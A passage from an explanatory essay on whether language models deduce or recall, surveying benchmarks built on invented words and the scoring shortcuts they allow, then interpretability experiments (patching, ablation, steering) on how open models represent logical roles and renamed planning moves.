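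*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) shows how little this kind of practice can transfer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did well on new tasks from the planning domains in its training data, but produced no valid plans on 500 tasks from two other domains. It wrote its moves in the correct format and seldom broke the rules, but the moves looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The researchers caution that they tested one small model on two unseen domains, and that a larger model might transfer more. Still, a tester who had used only new tasks from the familiar domains would have concluded that this model could plan.

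The same doubt applies to the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated. The tasks were new and the names random, but the eight domains had been public since at least 2023, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers of Gemini or GPT-5 trained their models on other tasks generated from those domains. Invented names cannot remove this doubt, so testers also need kinds of puzzle that the model has not practised.

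## Deduction about invented categories and its shortcuts

The third premise is that a model that answers correctly without help from memory must have reasoned. This is false if some surface feature of the question reveals the answer. Questions about invented categories are useful for finding such features, because a program writes each question with its proof. A tester can compare a model's steps with the proof and count anything in the text that might predict the answer.

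### How PrOntoQA makes a question

The program that generates PrOntoQA, a benchmark by Saparov and He, creates a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each of which belongs to the next and may have a property. It then puts a named individual into one category and moves up the chain for a chosen number of steps. Each step infers *g*(*a*) from *f*(*a*) and ∀*x* (*f*(*x*) → *g*(*x*)). The program writes every link and property as an English sentence and asks about either the conclusion or its negation, with equal probability.

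One of their items uses this line of categories:

jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Each arrow stands for a sentence such as "Zumpuses are tumpuses". All the categories except the last have a property. For example, zumpuses are feisty and dumpuses are not hot. The item also states that every yumpus is hot and that Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The proof that the answer is "false" has five steps: Alex is a tumpus, so a wumpus, so an impus, so a dumpus, and therefore not hot.

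The sentence about yumpuses is there to block a shortcut. Without it, only the sentence about dumpuses would mention being hot, and a solver could copy its "not" without checking whether Alex is a dumpus. When Saparov and He left such sentences out, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave almost perfect answers, so they added a sentence to every item that gives an unrelated category the opposite property.

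A solver can still answer correctly without a proof by favouring the category with more mentions. "Dumpus" appears in three sentences, while "yumpus" appears in only one because it is not part of the line. InstructGPT evidently didn't use this shortcut, since its accuracy fell to chance on the hardest five-step items, but a model trained on thousands of these items might learn it.

### Checking the steps

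The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate a model's written reasoning back into logic. For each step, it checks whether the conclusion follows from what came before and whether it belongs to the proof. A step that follows but leaves the proof is "misleading". This is how InstructGPT dealt with the question about Alex:

| Conclusion | Sentence used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus | The four links after "zumpus" | Four correct steps |
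| Alex is a vumpus | Dumpuses are vumpuses | Valid but misleading |
| Alex is a numpus | Every vumpus is a numpus | Valid, but no closer to the goal |
| Alex is a jompus | Numpuses are jompuses | Invalid, because the item has no such sentence |
| Alex is a rompus and a zumpus | The first two links in the line | Back at the starting point |
| Alex is feisty | Zumpuses are feisty | Valid but irrelevant |

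InstructGPT then answered "true". If it had answered "false" after the same steps, a tester who checked only the answer would have marked it correct.

Saparov and He ran 400 items for each combination of length, sentence order and kind of hierarchy. In five-step items about invented categories, about 93% of InstructGPT's steps were valid. When a proof failed, it most often first went wrong at a misleading step, one that was valid but off the correct path. The model could apply the rule but had trouble choosing among several valid steps, and the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Worked examples that included dead ends and recoveries made no real difference, with 55% of proofs correct with them and 54.5% without.

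InstructGPT did much better on true hierarchies of real categories than on hierarchies of invented ones, and its accuracy on the true hierarchies did not fall between three and five steps. Saparov and He think it used prior knowledge of animals to skip steps. It did slightly worse on false hierarchies of real categories than on invented ones. These results support using invented words, since real words raised the score when the hierarchy was true. The results date from September 2022 and do not show how current models perform.

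In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), McGinness and Baumgartner repeated the test on later models, using false hierarchies and items of one to three steps. With no special instructions, GPT-4 got 83% right in December 2023, GPT-4o 93% in September 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% in June 2025. Short PrOntoQA items have therefore been too easy for leading models since at least mid-2025.

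McGinness and Baumgartner also checked whether the correct answers included all the required steps. Given one solved example, the first release of Gemini answered 74% of the questions correctly, but 40% of those correct answers lacked a required step. Some of these omissions may have been harmless. Under the same conditions, all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers included every required step.

### Believable, unbelievable and nonsense syllogisms

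Psychologists have long used nonsense words as a neutral baseline when measuring how belief affects reasoning. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid. When the same argument is about wumpuses and jompuses, they have no prior beliefs about the conclusion.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues asked people and several language models to judge whether syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) were valid. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they answered "invalid" more often, and for most of them, their answers depended more on the logic. In an earlier experiment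 that the paper describes, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

With nonsense words, people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid", though the logic still had some influence. The nonsense words removed the effect of belief but not a general preference for one answer. That preference alone can earn points, since a model that always says "valid" gets 50% if half the arguments are valid.

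The models in that study, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now out of date. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 later models and included a version with invented words like "blargs" and "zimons". Twelve of the 14 did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was below 2 percentage points for the best models and reached 46.9 points among the weaker ones.

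A research competition in 2026, SemEval Task 11, made independence from belief part of the score. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, the formula was

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences the answers. If both quantities are in percentage points, a program with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34. A program that calls every argument valid has no content effect, so it scores 50 on a balanced set. Ignoring the meaning of the words is evidently not enough to show reasoning.

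### How a count can score 80%

Suppose a set of 100 true-or-false questions has these answers:

| Negations in the question | Answer "true" | Answer "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Even number | 40 | 10 |
| Odd number | 10 | 40 |

A solver that counts words like "no" and "not", then answers "true" if the count is even and "false" if it is odd, gets 80 questions right without any deduction. Neither the invented nouns nor the equal split between "true" and "false" answers prevents this shortcut.

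The shortcut also changes the meaning of higher scores. Imagine a model that deduces the answer to a share *r* of the questions and guesses the rest with accuracy *g*, where its guesses are equally good on both kinds of question. Its score is

*S* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, so *r* = (*S* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

A model that scores 90% has deduced 80% of the answers if it guesses the rest by tossing a coin, but only 50% if it guesses the rest by counting negations.

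A tester who knows about the shortcut can separately score the 20 questions on which it fails, where a solver that deduces every answer gets all 20 right and the counting solver gets none. The tester could also keep ten questions from each cell of the table, which makes the count useless but discards 60 of the 100 questions.

The ProofWriter benchmark has a stronger version of this problem. It consists of computer-generated rules and facts, with statements to prove or disprove. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, found a negation in 96% of the statements that the facts contradict and in only 7% of those that follow from them. A solver that answers "contradicted" when it sees a negation and "follows" otherwise is therefore right on 96% of the first group and 93% of the second, an average of 94.5%.

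### SimpleLogic and the features that remain

Some of these features come from logic itself rather than from careless test design. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied them with SimpleLogic, a set of problems in which the solver must decide whether a statement about Alice follows from given facts and rules. The problems use ordinary adjectives, such as "smart" and "sad", but the rules connect them arbitrarily, so their meanings don't help.

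Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. One program picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. The other picked the answers first and then added facts and rules that agreed with them. Either program could produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but with different frequencies. The researchers trained the older language model BERT on each program's problems and tested it on both sets. The table gives its accuracy by the number of steps a problem required.

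| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

A model that had learned the rules of logic would do well in every row. After training on both sets together, BERT scored high on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the second program. They also set BERT's internal numbers by hand so that it solved every SimpleLogic problem, so its size was not the obstacle.

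The number of rules was one feature BERT had learned to use. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more "true" answers. In the set generated by choosing the rules first, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. After Zhang and colleagues balanced most of the training set for this feature, accuracy on six-step problems generated by choosing the answers first rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

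Balancing becomes expensive when several features combine. If a share *p* of the problems with a certain combination have the same answer, a tester can keep all the others and only an equal number of these. That leaves a share 2(1 − *p*), so the tester has to generate

*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many problems as before. In the example with negations, *p* is 0.8 and *k* is 2.5. Zhang and colleagues worked out the cost for three features of SimpleLogic:

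| Problems with | Share answered "true" | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts and rules of a certain average length | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

They conclude that nobody can remove all such features, since the possible combinations are countless and some may be too complex for a person to think of. The argument is convincing when a tester generates problems at random and throws some away.

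A tester can do better by asking two questions about the same rules and facts, each with a different answer. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) did this in their benchmark, PROLONG, described in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. No feature of the shared text, such as the number of facts or rules, can then predict which answer is correct. A feature that also depends on the question still could. For example, their program makes one of the two statements unprovable by changing a name in one fact, which might leave the objects in that statement with one fewer mention.

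BERT's failure is also weak evidence about current models, because BERT had learned only to output an answer, without writing any steps. A model that writes out a derivation could apply the rules one at a time, and a tester could check whether it did.

### Conclusions that have to be withdrawn

In SimpleLogic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion, but everyday generalisations have exceptions. If atools normally glow and Kitylu is an atool, it is reasonable to conclude that Kitylu glows, but not after learning that Kitylu is an exception.

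DERELAB, the benchmark by Sadhu and colleagues, tests such changes in conversations about invented things. Each conversation begins with some general rules and a claim, then adds one fact at a time. After each addition, the model has to answer whether the claim holds ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). Some of these facts are exceptions, some are irrelevant, and some come from sources that differ in reliability. A program computes the correct answers by following the links between categories and checking for exceptions.

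There are three kinds of conversation. Those about default rules resemble the example with Kitylu. In the others, a property passes down either a single chain of categories or a branching tree, where an exception on one branch should not affect the others. The full set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. These are the scores of four of the models on whether the claim holds, with easy conversations before the slash and hard ones after it:

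| Model | Default rules | Single chain | Branching tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.2% / 79.1% | 93.2% / 74.6% | 95.9% / 81.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3% / 55.1% | 93.0% / 70.5% | 96.6% / 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode off | 78.8% / 65.3% | 90.7% / 62.5% | 91.0% / 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% / 31.4% | 85.8% / 53.9% | 73.2% / 36.4% |

Sadhu and colleagues then looked at cases where a model had just answered "yes". In the conversations about default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the claim, but only 3.5% when it defeated the claim. The model almost never withdrew a conclusion, yet it got 64% of the easy questions right. A program that simply repeated its previous answer would also have got many of those questions right. This contradicts the researchers' statement that correct responses about their invented things can only come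 from reasoning.

A model can assess a new fact correctly and still give the wrong answer. When a fact defeated a claim that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model identified the fact as weakening the claim 95.4% of the time, but changed its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. Reasoning in writing seems to help a great deal. For Qwen3-32B, the gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating facts was 67 percentage points with its thinking mode off and less than one point with it on. GPT-5.1 was tested without extended reasoning and is no longer current, so its 3.5% result does not show how the best current models would perform.

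### Longer problems

Adding steps makes the reasoning harder to guess, but a problem may have a shorter proof than the one used to generate it. Juran and colleagues measured this by looking for steps that occur in every possible proof. In the well-known FLD×2 set, problems with a stated length of five steps had only about two such steps on average. The exact number depends on which inferences count as a single step. For example, a solver may combine "All wumpuses are jompuses" and "All jompuses are tumpuses" into "All wumpuses are tumpuses" before considering Max.

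They then built problems in which every planned step was necessary and tested three open models on them. The table shows accuracy on the problems whose statement followed from the premises or contradicted them.

| Necessary steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

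When gpt-oss-120b failed, its output usually said that a premise was missing, but the premise was there in every error the researchers traced by hand. DeepSeek's perfect score is good evidence of deduction, because a count that predicts 80% or even 95% of answers can't produce a perfect score.

Problems with many necessary steps can still have shortcuts to the answer. When Juran and colleagues first trained small models on such problems, accuracy on one outside test was 11 points higher than after training on problems with few necessary steps. Most of this gain came from negation, which predicted the answer better in the problems with many necessary steps. With negation balanced, the researchers found no clear difference on any test.

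PROLONG has much longer problems, written in the programming language Prolog with symbols like "p" and "o1" in place of invented words. The longest chains have 22 levels of rules, and the text reaches about 62,000 tokens. On chains of more than ten levels, most of the eight models Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at 20 levels. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to 12 levels but was near chance at 22. Newer models have since replaced both.

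These failures are partly due to the amount of text. In a further test, four open models answered questions of different depths about programs of the same length, roughly 2,600 tokens. They got 86% right when the answer was stated as a fact and 68% when it required ten levels of rules. In a program of 133 tokens, they had found stated facts 99% of the time. A model may therefore score low on a long problem because it missed a sentence, rather than because it can't deduce.

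High scores on long problems may also reflect practice on such problems. DeepRD, a successor to PrOntoQA's proof tests, controls how many steps ahead a solver must look to choose the right next step. According to *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse between 10 and 64 steps when there was more than one path to consider. Yet in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to choose the right next step 98% of the time, without writing any intermediate steps, on problems that required looking as many as 256 steps ahead.

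The training problems came from the same kind of generator, with invented names like "zorbi", and became harder in stages. As with planning puzzles, the task stayed the same even when the names and problems were new. But Huang and colleagues found that training in stages gave better results on 11 outside benchmarks than the same amount of training in mixed order, which suggests that the models learned something more general. One of the largest gains was on ProofWriter, where the negation shortcut makes improvements hard to interpret.

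### Right answers for wrong reasons

The clearest evidence against the third premise comes from comparing correct answers in PROLONG with the reasons the models gave. At 22 levels, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 84 of the 100 questions about unprovable statements. It identified the missing fact in only 34 of these. In another 21 it named a provable fact as missing, and in the remaining 29 it gave no reasons or only vague ones. OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have found the missing fact more often than this suggests. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 itself to classify the reasons, and checked a tenth of the problems by hand.

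DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose reasoning is public, did worse. It correctly called 91 of the 100 unprovable statements unprovable, but it identified the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. It also called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable. Nearly all its correct answers came from a tendency to answer "no" to long problems, and it would have scored 91% on a test made up only of unprovable statements.

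Balanced answers expose this habit by lowering the overall score to about 47%. Checking the proofs also reveals which individual answers were lucky, which the overall score can't. A solver that chooses at random between two valid options at each of ten steps has a 50% chance of getting the right answer but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the one correct path.

A tester who combines paired questions, varied lengths and proof checking can therefore rule out most guessing. Varied problems also make memorised templates impractical, as they do for Block's machine, so a high score on such a test is good evidence that the model applies rules. A proof check can't establish that the written steps produced the answer, since a model might settle on "false" first and write a proof to fit. To investigate this, researchers have disabled parts of models while the models worked on PrOntoQA items.

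## Evidence from inside the model

Someone may have to examine how answers are produced to distinguish Block's table of stored answers from a program that applies rules. Researchers can do this with models whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are public. They can record the model's internal activity as it processes text about wumpuses, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes.

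### Activations and how to change them

Each layer of a model adds a value to each number in a token's embedding. These changing numbers are the model's activations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. Unlike the weights, which stay the same for every question, the activations depend on the text. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In "Max is a wumpus", for example, a head might carry information about "Max" to the position of "wumpus".

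A researcher can train a simple classifier to read something off the activations, such as whether an argument is valid. This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers replace activations with those from another prompt (patching), remove part of them (ablation), or add something to them (steering). In its simplest form, steering changes an activation **h** to

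**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where **v** is a list of numbers that stands for some property and α sets the strength. If **v** is the average difference between a model's activations on French and on English text, adding it may make the model answer in French.

### Copying with induction heads

Suppose a text made of random tokens contains "xq bv" and later ends in "xq". Many models will predict "bv", even if the two tokens never occurred together in training. Researchers at Anthropic described the circuit responsible in 2021 and 2022. It uses two attention heads in different layers:

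1. At "bv", the first head copies in information about the token before it, so this position now carries the label "comes after xq".
2. At the second "xq", the other head, called an induction head, matches "xq" with that label and copies "bv" forward as the prediction.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) searched for such heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using a prompt with a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. When each token appeared again, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed it the first time.

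This process needs neither recall nor multi-step deduction. It also doesn't depend on what a sentence means. After "No wumpus is a jompus", the circuit would still make "jompus" a more likely continuation of "wumpus is a". It therefore can't answer the question about Max by itself, but it could complete "Max is a …" with "wumpus" if the text had already stated that Max is a wumpus. A test made up of questions whose answers are already stated in the text would satisfy the first two premises, and a model could get full marks on it by copying.

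### Turning tokens into variables

Copying is not enough when the answer depends on a pattern rather than a particular token. In Yang and colleagues' main task, a prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the incomplete "ks ixe". The correct answer is "ks", because the third token in each example repeats the first (ABA). In other prompts, it repeats the second (ABB). Neither "ks" nor "ixe" occurs in the examples, so an induction head has no earlier case to copy. Given two examples, Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of these prompts correctly.

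Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens in each example and represent the third token by its role, A or B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the examples to predict the role that comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token with that role in the incomplete line, in this case "ks".

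To test this, they patched activations between pairs of prompts like these:

| Pattern | Examples | Incomplete line | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The third token of each example is the same in both prompts, and so is the correct answer. If the activations only represented particular tokens, moving them from the second prompt to the first should still leave "ks" as the answer. If they represented roles, the first prompt should now follow ABB, which makes the answer "ixe". The researchers measured the shift as

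*s* = [ℓ′(ixe) − ℓ′(ks)] − [ℓ(ixe) − ℓ(ks)],

where ℓ is the model's raw score for a continuation before patching and ℓ′ is the score afterwards. For a small number of heads in early and middle layers, *s* was clearly positive.

The model also needed these heads to answer correctly. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads, since scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.11.

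The researchers repeated the patching on 12 more open models. All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models did almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three types of head. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of the first type of head. The same three stages appeared in letter-string and verbal analogy tasks, although different verbal relations seemed to rely on different heads.

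This is good evidence that a model can treat an unfamiliar token as a variable, which it also has to do to apply "every X is a Y" to wumpuses. But completing ABA is much simpler than following a chain of deductions. The "variables" were also not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues answer this objection by training a decoder to recognise the pattern from one set of tokens. It identified the pattern in completely different tokens more than 98% of the time, so part of the representation must be independent of the particular tokens.

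A model can also have this circuit and still do badly. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found them operating well before the models became accurate. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. One example is enough to determine the pattern, so the low original score did not mean the models lacked the means to use it.

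### High scores without the circuit

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They averaged the activations at the third token over prompts of each kind, then swapped one average for the other. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer for the opposite pattern.

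With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks had a flip rate of 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy. With at least 500 tokens, it was close to 100%. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate to 95% even with the small vocabulary. Much longer training on two patterns also eventually increased it sharply. Li and Webb conclude that the networks with a low flip rate had first learned a solution based on statistics about individual tokens.

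In another experiment, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B during training. When every token was restricted to one role, accuracy on prompts of the same kind stayed near the maximum, but the flip rate was almost zero. Networks with the 100-token vocabulary failed when the roles were reversed. A developer who trained a model on thousands of questions in which "wumpus" was always the first category and "jompus" the second could create a similar weakness, and a test that kept those roles would not reveal it.

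However, a low flip rate doesn't prove that a network lacks a general rule, because the intervention changes only the third token and the network might compare the tokens at a later position instead. Even the networks with high flip rates reproduced only the first of Yang and colleagues' three stages and used a different method for the rest. Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same correct answers, and more than one of these mechanisms generalises.

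### How "attack" comes to stand for "pick up"

Planning puzzles require a much longer process. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, on 300 four-block Blocksworld puzzles. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and 35% with the original Mystery words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The researchers also made other sets of names for the moves and facts. Apart from one set of random strings, accuracy ranged from 5% to just under half. Here are some of the results:

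| "Pick up", "put down", "stack", "unstack" | Solved |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

(The Mystery words have a slightly lower score here than in the first evaluation.)

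Kharlapenko and colleagues think words from a single field, such as gardening, are harder for the model to separate from their usual meanings, which would explain the first two rows. But the invented words in the third row have no usual meanings, and the model did no better with them than with "attack" and "feast". It is hard to know why from only one set of invented words.

The model scored highest on the random strings because it recognised the puzzle. Its written reasoning identified the task as Blocksworld and matched the strings to the familiar moves. This reasoning took only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other sets. The researchers saw no sign of this recognition in the reasoning for the other names they examined. They suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data, and they left the random strings out of the rest of their analysis.

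Here the names with the least meaning led to the most recall, the opposite of what the second premise predicts. But the model need not have seen a renamed version in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro also identified Blocksworld when the names were replaced with random strings, and the rules alone may be enough to identify the puzzle.

For the other names, the researchers examined how the model's representation of each move changed as it reasoned. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the activations wherever the name of a move had recently appeared. They then subtracted the average for all four moves:

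**r̃**ₐ = **r**ₐ − (**r**₁ + **r**₂ + **r**₃ + **r**₄)/4.

The remainder is what distinguishes one move, *a*, from the others. If the model infers what "attack" does, its representation of "attack" should become more like its representation of "illuminate", which stands for the same move in another set.

The representations did converge in this way, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model tends to stop examining single moves and start combining them into plans. Representations of different moves grew further apart, and those of the renamed moves came to resemble those of the ordinary ones, so "attack" ended up close to "pick up".

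This supports the view that the model builds a representation of what each move does, largely independent of its name. It doesn't rule out recall, because a model that recognised Blocksworld without mentioning it could also come to represent "attack" as "pick up". The researchers argue against this on the grounds that the written reasoning never mentions Blocksworld.

### Do the refined representations help?

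To test whether the model used these representations, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from late in successful attempts and added them early in attempts at other puzzles. Each new activation was two thirds the original and one third the refined representation, rescaled to the original activation's length. Some of the added representations came from the same set of names, and others were averages over all the sets.

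The largest gain for the original Mystery words was 11 percentage points, but this was the best result from four layers, on about 100 puzzles. Averaged over 14 sets of names, the statistically significant gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The researchers made eight such comparisons, and none of the results would remain significant after the usual correction for that many tests.

The researchers also ran a smaller, exploratory test in which they gave each move the representation of a different move. Accuracy in later layers improved about as much as it had with the correct representations, so the improvement in those layers can't have come from information about which move was which.

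Other interventions give somewhat better evidence. Replacing the model's own representations with averages over all the names worked better when the researchers matched each average to the right move than when they shuffled the averages. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about 1.1. The model therefore seems to make some use of these representations, but they explain only a small part of its success.

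QwQ-32B's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, makes the results harder to interpret as a sign of reasoning. It solved none of the puzzles with the original Mystery words, but when it read the reasoning QwQ had written, its representations converged in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. Ordinary language models evidently adapt to a word's new use when they read enough relevant text, but this adaptation can't be sufficient for solving the puzzle.

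According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, QwQ adds the ability to write that text for itself. This fits the large benefit of written reasoning in other tests with invented words. It also means that finding converging representations in a model is not enough to show that the model can plan.

### Disabling deduction but not memory

If deduction and recall use different parts of a model, it should be possible to disable one without the other. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tried this with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. The models had to judge short arguments such as "If the wumpus is cold, then it is loud. The wumpus is loud. Therefore, the wumpus is cold." (This one is invalid, because the wumpus might be loud for another reason.)

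A list of 4,096 activations is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest number of directions in that space that a model needs to judge the arguments. At one layer, they replaced each activation **h** with

**μ** + *UU*ᵀ(**h** − **μ**),

where **μ** is the average activation on unrelated text and *U* contains the chosen directions. This keeps variation along those directions and discards everything else. They adjusted *U* until the model behaved as it had before. Then they did the opposite, removing those directions and keeping the rest.

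With only two directions kept in layer 22 of Qwen, or one in layer 21 of Gemma, the models still judged 96% to 99% of the arguments correctly on average, but they fell to chance or below on factual questions, recalling words from a list, naming ink colours and multiplication. Removing the same directions reduced the judgements to chance and left the other tasks almost unchanged. The researchers had found the directions using real words, but the effects were the same for arguments in invented words.

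So judging an argument and recalling a fact depend on at least partly separate activations, and judging an argument depends on the same ones whether its words are real or invented. But one or two directions are too few to contain the whole deduction. They may carry only its result, "valid" or "invalid", from the layers that compute it to the layers that produce the answer. In Qwen, the two directions neatly separated valid arguments from invalid ones, as this explanation predicts. The same directions could also carry a result the model reached through a shortcut.

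The researchers showed that, in the middle layers, the directions did more than control whether the model wrote "1" or "2". When they removed the directions there, the model still answered factual questions correctly, whether the answer options were labelled 1 and 2 or A and B. In Qwen's last tested layer, the directions only controlled the choice between "1" and "2". Removing them prevented correct answers to factual questions with options labelled 1 and 2, but not to the same questions with options labelled A and B.

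On multi-step questions in the style of PrOntoQA, by contrast, both interventions reduced accuracy. The directions were needed but not sufficient, presumably because the model also has to keep track of the categories it has reached. Models could answer an earlier version of these questions without deduction. Whenever the correct answer was "false", the question named a category that appeared nowhere in the text, so checking for the word gave the correct answer to all 800 questions. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one. If the researchers had kept the first version, they could have found directions used to spot a missing word and mistaken them for directions used in deduction.

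### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a broader claim. They compared four open models' activations on questions that need reasoning, such as school maths problems, and questions that need memory, such as the name of a capital city. The direction is simply

**r** = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on memory questions),

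measured at the last token of the question. Questions of the two kinds fell on opposite sides of a boundary, even when they came from different subjects or languages.

Adding **r** generally improved answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved answers to memory questions. The size of the effect varied widely. Gemma2-9B's score rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only from 61.9% to 63.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mistral-7B did not improve on a multilingual set of maths problems.

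Hong and colleagues also tested GSM-Symbolic, which changes details such as the numbers in GSM8K problems. Subtracting **r** lowered accuracy more on the changed problems than on the originals. They suggest that the models could still answer some of the originals from memory. If **r** really separates reasoning from recall, researchers could run the same kind of test on disguised questions. If suppressing reasoning widened the gap in accuracy between the original and disguised questions, that would point to memory.

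But the direction may represent the type of question rather than the way the model answers it. The researchers measure **r** before the model has written anything, and maths problems differ from questions about capitals in many ways. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined this in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 400 questions of similar length. One direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones with 99.75% accuracy. A classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 96%.

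The direction also differed between versions of the model. Nabi compared the original with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Both versions separated the questions almost perfectly, but the average similarity between their directions was only 0.45, where 1 would mean identical. A researcher who applied the original model's direction to the new version could therefore misread the results.

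Hong and colleagues' steering result is better evidence than the separation, since vocabulary alone doesn't explain why adding **r** should help with maths. But it shows only that **r** affects performance, not that the model answers questions on the "reasoning" side by reasoning. They did not test nonsense-word questions. A question about wumpuses could easily fall on the "reasoning" side even if the model uses a shortcut to answer it.

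### From small open models to the strongest ones

The models in these studies have at most 72 billion parameters, and most are far smaller. Kean and Boix-Adsera switched off extended reasoning, and Hong and colleagues mainly studied questions with short answers. The strongest models usually write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a result about one layer at one moment may describe only a small part of what they do.

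Some findings probably carry over better than others to newer models. Induction heads and the circuit for ABA patterns involve general abilities, and Yang and colleagues found the circuit in every model that did the task well, across three families. Much stronger models very likely can treat a new token as a variable too. They are less likely to use the same heads, layers or directions, since Li and Webb got different mechanisms by changing the training data, and Nabi found that further training moved a direction within the same model. QwQ's 35% on renamed puzzles is weak evidence about current models, some of which solve far larger puzzles.

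The developer of a commercial model could run similar experiments on it, for example checking how soon its representation of "tltezi" comes to resemble that of "pick up". If the resemblance appeared before the model had worked through any of the rules, that would suggest the model had recognised Blocksworld, even if its written reasoning never mentioned blocks.

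## What a lower score on disguised questions shows

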